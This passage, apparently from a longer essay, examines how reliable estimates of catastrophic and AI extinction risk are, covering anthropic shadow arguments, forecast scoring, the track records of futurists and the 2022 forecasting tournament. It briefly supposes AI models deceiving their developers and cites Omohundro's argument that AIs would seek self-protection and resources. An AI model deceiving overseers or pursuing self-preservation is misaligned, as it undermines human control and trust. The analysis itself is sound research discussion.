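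Castle Bravo is good evidence that skilled people can get a model badly wrong even when they know that lives depend on it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the failures and forget the tests that went as planned. The designers were also estimating the size of an explosion rather than a tiny probability, and they were wrong by a factor of two to four. A flawed argument about a one in a billion risk could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

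### A guess inside the formula

One could object that P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate and that people have "very little idea" what value to give it. In their example, the final answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
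|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If somebody finds an arithmetic error in a proof that a new kind of bread is harmless, the bread is probably still harmless. The right value for P(*X*|not *A*) is the risk a person would have assigned without the argument, and for most activities that is tiny. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The risk from a new collider is harder to dismiss because physicists have described ways it might do harm.

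Another objection is that the argument about flawed arguments may itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply by supposing a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then about one in ten million (0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million), which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula therefore gives good reason to disbelieve anyone who claims to know that a poorly understood risk is one in a billion, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. It also suggests that independent arguments would strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to arguments that rely on the same theory, because a mistake in that theory could invalidate both.

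### What survivors can learn from the past

The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument affects many attempts to estimate risks from history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate it with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a chance *P* that one erupts during some past period, and a chance *Q* that humanity survives the eruption. There are three possible histories:

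- No eruption, with probability 1 − *P*
- An eruption that people survive, with probability *PQ*
- An eruption that kills everyone, with probability *P*(1 − *Q*)

Nobody is left to study the third history. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. On 1,000 identical planets, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, but people would survive on only 50 of the planets with one. So 50 of the 550 planets with survivors would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 50%, 5.5 times the share among planets with survivors.

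The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If *Q* is zero, survivors never find the catastrophe in their past, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that people should have "no confidence" in probabilities estimated from history for events certain to cause extinction. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and think it leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from outside the Earth's history can help. For instance, astronomers can count the asteroids near the Earth today, and that count doesn't depend on whether past impacts spared human ancestors.

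The formula is correct, but philosophers dispute the conclusion. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlook survival itself as evidence. If deadly eruptions were common, people probably wouldn't have lasted this long, so their survival is evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas finds that this evidence exactly offsets the bias in the record.

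An example with 11 periods shows the cancellation. As before, people survive an eruption 10% of the time. Those alive today find exactly one eruption in their past and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Which value the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
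| Survivors then find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is more typical of a dangerous planet than of a safe one. But few people on the dangerous planet would have survived to read the record, and accounting for this makes the evidence favour 1/11, the frequency the survivors observed. The same holds for any record, because the probability of surviving *k* eruptions in *n* periods is proportional to *Pᵏ*(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*Qᵏ*, and *Qᵏ* is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

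The dispute is now about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of the Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from finding that none died of a heart attack at 60, because the researcher chose only people who had lived to 100. A researcher who picked ten young people at random and saw all of them reach 100 would learn a lot. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the centenarians in the first study, because only survivors can ask the question.

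Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whether or not humans did. The Martian can clearly treat human survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, so the two should agree. This argument is persuasive, but, as Thomas admits, it depends on a contested assumption about how people should reason when the number of people who exist is a matter of chance. Philosophers and scientists are still working on the foundations of such reasoning. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that uses all the evidence a person has. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the problem is an ordinary one of uncertain selection, not one specific to observers.

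Even if Thomas is right, a short record cannot confirm a small probability, and advanced AI has almost no record. If the annual risk of a catastrophe were about 3.7%, there would still be a 5% chance of going eighty years without one. To reject an annual risk of one in a million with the same confidence, people would need about three million years without a catastrophe, roughly 15 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

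### Three ways to estimate extinction by AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by using past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or offering a personal judgement. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any they have seen, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics relates the size of an asteroid to how often one that large arrives. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

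Even plentiful data can give unreliable estimates of extreme events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span about three orders of magnitude, and reaching extinction requires extending the pattern by another seven. If the pattern, plotted as a line, curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. New weapons could make it much higher.

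Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show what it takes to derive a probability from theory. Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands the development of AI that well. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control over AI.

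That leaves personal judgement. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave estimates that differed by orders of magnitude, and some of their written reasons were highly speculative. One was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge to make their hunches better than anyone else's. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) similarly mocks the habit of making up a number when the considerations become too complicated.

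Their case is strongest against precise figures. They admit that extinction by AI differs from other events only in degree, so loosely similar cases deserve little weight, but not necessarily none. A judgement can also rest on evidence without following from a formula. If safety researchers keep finding that AI models deceive their developers, for example, it is reasonable to worry more, even if nobody can say how many percentage points to add to the probability.

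### How many forecasts would expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot justify a forecaster's probability for a rare event, because forecasters can greatly overestimate tiny risks without their scores revealing it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They find that F, the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

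These figures depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that F and G answer *different* questions. Write *ε* for G's floor of 0.01. Only questions with a true probability below *ε* separate the two forecasters, and those are 1% of the total. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is:

- Logarithmic score: *d* = *ε*²/4 = 0.000025
- Brier score: *d* = *ε*³/3 = 0.00000033

F has to accumulate enough of this advantage to outweigh luck. When the forecasters answer different questions, each may get an easier or harder set, so luck affects every answer. The variance of a single score, which measures the effect of luck, is 1/4 for the logarithmic score and 7/180 for the Brier score. The number of questions each forecaster must answer is

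*N* = 2 × 1.645² × variance / *d*²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. This comes to about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they were estimating orders of magnitude, 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶, and left out the constants.

If F and G answer the *same* questions, most of the luck cancels. They give identical answers to 99% of the questions and so get identical scores on them. The variance that matters is now that of the difference between their scores, which is only about *ε*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *ε*⁴/3 for the Brier score. The formula becomes

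*N* = 1.645² × variance of the difference / *d*²

The logarithmic score needs 2.706 × 0.000025 / 0.000025², or about 108,000 questions, and the Brier score needs about 81,000. Of those 108,000 questions, only about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing. An organiser who asked only questions with a true probability below 1% would therefore need about 1,100.

| What the forecasters answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
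|---|---|---|
| Different questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 | About 810 |

The smallest figures are approximate because only five or six events would happen in 1,100 such questions, which is too few for the normal distribution to describe chance variation accurately. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 questions.

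Large overestimates are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecaster was probably wrong, because a true probability of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore mistaken that overestimates of rare events are undetectable in general. A well-designed test could detect them with a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

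Checking a small probability is practical when people can repeat the event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often an AI model will give a dangerous answer once people use it on a large scale. The researchers measure the probability of a dangerous answer to each of many queries, track how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend. Evaluators can check a forecast about 10,000 queries by running that many.

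No similar test exists for extinction, because nobody has 300 independent cases of humanity building superintelligent AI. An organiser could test forecasters on other rare events, such as bank failures or earthquakes, but a forecaster who judged those well might still misjudge AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year should convince nobody. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock agree that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because short-term questions that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

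Underestimates of extinction risk are just as hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the logarithmic score encourages people to report the high end of their range because it heavily penalizes ruling out an event that then happens, but nobody would be left to apply that penalty after an extinction.

### How people report very small chances

People also struggle to express small probabilities consistently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast major risks, asked 912 college graduates about extinction by AI before 2100.

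The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". titotal reports that the median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

titotal attributes most of this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. People usually use percentages for quantities between 1 and 100, and use "1 in X" for things like lotteries. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity in a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of a 600,000-fold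 effect would be large.

Neither format is clearly the right one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes evidence that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly. Modesty can also cause exaggeration. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Researchers could test which format brings people closer to the scientific estimate for events like this, whose frequency scientists know fairly well. Ezra Karger, who helped run the institute's study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

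Some researchers now use AI models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities that several leading models estimate each week after searching the web. The models can estimate the risk for many dates and levels of severity, and how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower. Comparing these estimates makes some mistakes easy to find, such as a higher probability for a disaster that kills a billion people than for one that kills at least a million.

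Consistent answers can still be wrong. The best language models approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, but that doesn't show that they are accurate about catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop for risk researchers, describes a study in which language models gave coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risks. The report lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem, and says human experts disagree too much to provide a reliable standard.

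### Rough numbers or none

Forecasters who defend these probabilities reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" has made an estimate, but a vague one that different people will interpret differently. Explicit numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who give 10% and one in a million can ask each other what would change their minds, and may find that they disagree mainly about whether AI will soon enable a major cyberattack.

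When forecasters give numbers, readers can also catch contradictions that words such as "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the American power grid, and says that such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in 1,000. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate.

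People can also judge forecasters by their answers to nearer-term questions. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others have reason to doubt that person's view of how it will develop. This is a good argument for publishing numbers and the reasons for them, although publishing them doesn't make a 10% estimate of extinction accurate.

The unreliability of the estimates also weakens confident dismissals, including Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction about the effect of restricting AI. A commenter on their essay made this point and added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

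*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers often have nothing better than rough, contested probabilities. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers warned NASA that the launch was dangerous. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice that carries risks.

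Critics often call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by describing an enormous harm with a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the critics dispute those probabilities, so the reply persuades only people who already give the estimates some weight. The Challenger engineers had a stronger case because they could point to damaged seals from earlier flights.

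## How past long-range forecasts turned out

People have published thousands of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead, and many of the target dates have passed. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts had been. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that very little can be learned from the old forecasts, mainly because they are hard to grade.

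### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser found a few studies that had checked large collections of long-range forecasts, including one on the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. All of these studies had serious weaknesses, so Open Philanthropy paid for a new one that aimed to grade at least 400 forecasts.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Another expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers checking these forecasts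 could find figures only for other years.

Forecasters rarely stated their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. Few studies had a baseline, a simple method that a good forecaster should beat. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 shows why a baseline matters. The actual level was about 370, so the error was under 3%. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecasters overestimated the *rise* by about a quarter. A straight line through the previous ten years would have given about 353, so they still beat the obvious baseline, which neither error figure shows on its own.

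One problem with the new study was that it treated every forecast as a claim that something would *first* happen in about a given year. A 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would exist in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been there since 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

The review found that almost nobody had set out to learn whether long-range forecasting works, so it doesn't show that such forecasting fails. Even the best-known exercises had no plan for checking the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making numerical long-range forecasts about its own grants so that it would eventually have a record to study.

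### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, later tried something simpler. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories and not for being right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction about technology. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

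| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous cases | Share right, counting ambiguous cases as wrong | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasts impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor, and concluded that forecasts about AI deserve attention even if they are only as good as these. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb's own report, is less favorable, concluding that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible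 either".

That summary is fair, but it supports less than Karnofsky wanted. A 45% hit rate across the predictions a writer chose to make doesn't mean that each one had a 45% chance of coming true. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel, and only one of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear outcome came true. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

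Graders disagree partly because they read the same sentence differently. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because the passage is about old people retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein seemed to mean travel for the masses. Anyone who read the sentence alone would mark it right, since Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one Asimov article that Arb had graded. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both found. An earlier model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run.

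The inventor Ray Kurzweil has rated his predictions as far more accurate than other assessors have. In one review of his predictions for 2009, he counted 102 of 108 as correct, and in another, 127 of 147. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that nine volunteers assessed 172 of his statements, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". On a different list of 59 Kurzweil predictions, about 7% came true exactly as written. By that strict standard, other well-known futurists scored 10% at best.

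Much of this disagreement is about which predictions deserve credit, not about what happened. Someone deciding whether to invest in a technology needs the strict standard, because an investor who is nearly right about a date can still lose all the money. The looser standard is enough for someone deciding which dangers to study. Comparisons between forecasters are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Heinlein, for example, has the lowest share of correct predictions on all three measures in the table.

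### Borders and nuclear weapons

Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions, with fixed sets of answers, before anyone knew what would happen. He published the project in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were not very accurate on questions one or two years ahead, and only slightly less accurate on longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Open Philanthropy found in the project's figures that the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average on the shorter questions and about 16 on the longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. That decline is much smaller than people imply when they cite the project, as they often do, as proof that experts do no better than chance five years out.

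Few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had reached their end dates by 2005. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

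A likely reason is that a bomb programme takes many years and needs large facilities that a specialist can learn about. Pakistan and North Korea, which both tested their first weapons after 1988, already had programmes by then. To do well on borders, a forecaster in 1988 had to anticipate that the Soviet Union would break up into fifteen countries three years later.

This is the best evidence that expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, but it concerns events with precedents. In 1988, several countries already had nuclear weapons, and many states had broken up before. Part of AI development resembles a bomb programme, since data centres and chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. But nobody has a 25-year record of forecasting anything like people losing control of the AI systems that run in those data centres.

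### Five famous predictions about AI

Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions into four types: dates for a milestone, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (this method will work), and general claims about what AI will be like or what obstacles it faces. They also ask what each prediction is based on, such as a model, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement.

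Forecasts of dates turned out worst. Of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such dates contain little useful information.

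The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. The organisers were the best experts available and divided the problem sensibly, but they wrongly assumed that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would also be easy for a computer. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed these tasks "even today", but AI systems now converse fluently, solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, and do a growing share of the research that improves their successors. The organisers correctly predicted what machines could do, but expected it about seven decades too early.

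The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field of AI in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He had no background in computing, yet he correctly predicted that early successes would give way to long disappointment because computers could not cope with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues took this as a warning about judging forecasters, since by any reasonable test in 1965 the Dartmouth group deserved more trust. But Dreyfus also thought digital computers were close to their limit, and language models now handle well the ambiguity and context he thought would stop them. His forecasts would have looked far more accurate than the Dartmouth group's in 1985, but the comparison is now mixed.

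In his Chinese room argument (1980), John Searle imagined a person who gives fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules for arranging characters, without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer program would not understand either. Searle did not mean this as a forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues drew testable predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that the AI of the time, which used hand-written rules for handling symbols, would fail, and it did. Another was that a project using brain-like components would beat one using ordinary programming, which they considered too early to judge. The neural networks that have since become dominant are loosely modelled on the brain but run as programs on ordinary chips, so the second prediction could be counted as right or wrong.

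One assessment of Kurzweil's forecasts advised relying on his model more than on his personal judgment. His better predictions extended the steady growth in computing power, but he graded his own record far too generously to learn from his mistakes. The assessment also tested his claim that biological evolution and technology follow a single accelerating curve by considering how history could have gone differently. One extra meteor impact could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, so the dates on that curve look accidental. It is much harder to imagine a technological society in which computers did not improve rapidly.

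Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives" (2008) argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that AI systems could behave this way. The claim that they very probably will needs further assumptions, such as that an AI will pursue one simple goal at the expense of everything else, which people rarely do. Researchers now have systems capable enough to test this on, which nobody had in 2014.

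Armstrong and colleagues also separated progress that needs only hard work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and in 2014 they saw no good way to predict when somebody would settle it. They argued that if building human-level AI takes such insights, any predicted date for its arrival needs a much wider margin of error.

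### Atomic power, famine and the ozone layer

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Nine years later a team in Chicago produced one.

Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. When physicists fired protons at atoms, nearly all the protons missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Nobody in 1933 could have known about nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, and even Szilard didn't know which element would work. But James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, and physicists understood that a particle without electric charge could enter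 a nucleus easily. The evidence in 1933 therefore justified saying that no known method would work, but not that none ever would. Rutherford may have seen this himself, since the historian John Jenkin argues that he privately warned a British official that atomic energy might one day matter for defence.

Predictions of disaster have failed just as badly. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. A later edition changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people. New wheat varieties had already given India a record harvest in the year the book came out, so Ehrlich's certainty was unreasonable even then.

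*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge. Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT built a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century and is followed by collapse. The team presented the runs as patterns of behaviour, not exact predictions. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington's comparison, published in 2021, found that the data most closely matched two other runs, one ending in collapse and the other in a gentler decline.

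The model runs in *The Limits to Growth* look much alike until about the present and separate only afterwards, so a good match with data up to 2020 cannot show which run the world will follow. In 1972 people could know that growth in the use of a fixed stock must end, but not how large the stock was or how fast technology would stretch it. Critics at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that adding steady technical improvement to the model could prevent the collapse, so the result depended on an assumption that nobody could check.

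In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. People acted on the warning. The chemistry was sound, but forecasts of how much ozone would be lost were unreliable. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%, and in 1984 it estimated only 2–4%. A year later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

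Governments agreed to cut CFCs in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Using chemistry that scientists have since tested against the Antarctic measurements, a NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that unchecked CFC use would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The warning should therefore not be counted as a false alarm just because the worst never happened. The scientists who gave it had identified the mechanism years before they knew how large the ozone loss would be or where it would occur, and that was enough to justify action. Those who warn about AI also describe a mechanism, but they have no equivalent of the laboratory chemistry that made the ozone warning convincing in 1974.

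### A century of economic data

Some slowly changing quantities allow a proper test of long-range forecasts. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used records going back to the late nineteenth century from 23 mostly rich countries. They fitted simple statistical models to 48 years of data, such as 1871 to 1918. For each model, they calculated a range that should have a 68% chance of containing average growth over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, and checked whether it did. They then moved the 48-year period forward a year and repeated the test until the data ran out.

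The simplest model assumes that growth varies at random around a fixed average. Its range is

average ± *σ* √(1/*h* + 1/*T*)

where *σ* is the typical yearly variation, *h* is the number of years ahead and *T* is the number of years of past data. If *σ* is 5 percentage points and *T* is 48, the range is ±5.1 points for next year, ±1.7 for the average of the next ten years and ±1.0 for the next fifty. Good and bad years cancel out, so a distant average can be *easier* to forecast than next year, as long as the underlying process stays the same.

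The forecast ranges worked fairly well for American growth, containing 65 of 90 ten-year averages (72%) and 41 of 50 fifty-year averages (82%). Across all countries and models, the median share of growth outcomes that fell within the range was 70%, close to the 68% target, but results varied widely. At ten years, 58% of the tests came within ten points of the target, and at fifty years only 19% did. The ranges did much worse for interest rates. Those for long-term rates typically contained the outcome only 31% of the time, so anyone relying on them would have been badly overconfident.

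Even a century of data provides few tests of fifty-year forecasts. The 50 or so forecasts for each country overlap so heavily that they contain only one separate fifty-year period. Lunsford and West tested 68% ranges instead of 95% ones because extreme outcomes are too rare to check with a century of data. Catastrophes are among the most extreme outcomes, so forecasts of them are especially hard to check.

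### Which forecasts survive

People are more likely to remember forecasts that came true, so the remembered ones are a biased sample. Szilard is famous because the chain reaction worked, and few people remember inventors whose equally plausible ideas went nowhere. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein may have stayed famous partly because the futures they imagined resembled what later happened. Selection also skews accuracy percentages, which usually leave out vague predictions. A forecaster who is vague when unsure will therefore look more accurate than one who always commits to a date.

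Predictions of human extinction are subject to the most extreme selection effect. Every one whose date has passed was wrong, but survivors would find this no matter how high the risk had been. Ehrlich's failed famine predictions are real evidence against his methods, because a famine would have left many people alive to check them. The failure of past extinction predictions is much weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely.

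If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, people may still learn something about extinction risk from how long humanity has lasted. With a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction each year, humanity would have had only about a 2% chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the risk from volcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards has probably been lower than that. But this reasoning covers only dangers that were present all along, which nuclear weapons and advanced AI were not. In 1938 no atomic bomb had ever destroyed a city, but nobody could have used that record to judge the risk of it happening in 1945.

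## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Researchers can ask people to estimate probabilities even when there is no historical record. A survey usually collects each person's answers once. A forecasting tournament gives participants weeks to study the questions, lets them debate, and rewards accuracy. Its organisers can also score the short-term forecasts long before the outcomes of the long-term ones are known.

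### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team read another team's written arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and also rewarded written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about 2050 or 2100, they rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

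The median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by then (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

The two groups' estimates differed partly because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When the organisers asked them to assume it would, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%.

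Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side's arguments had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, since people who learn that a well-informed colleague disagrees should usually shift their views a little. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will live to see whether they were right.

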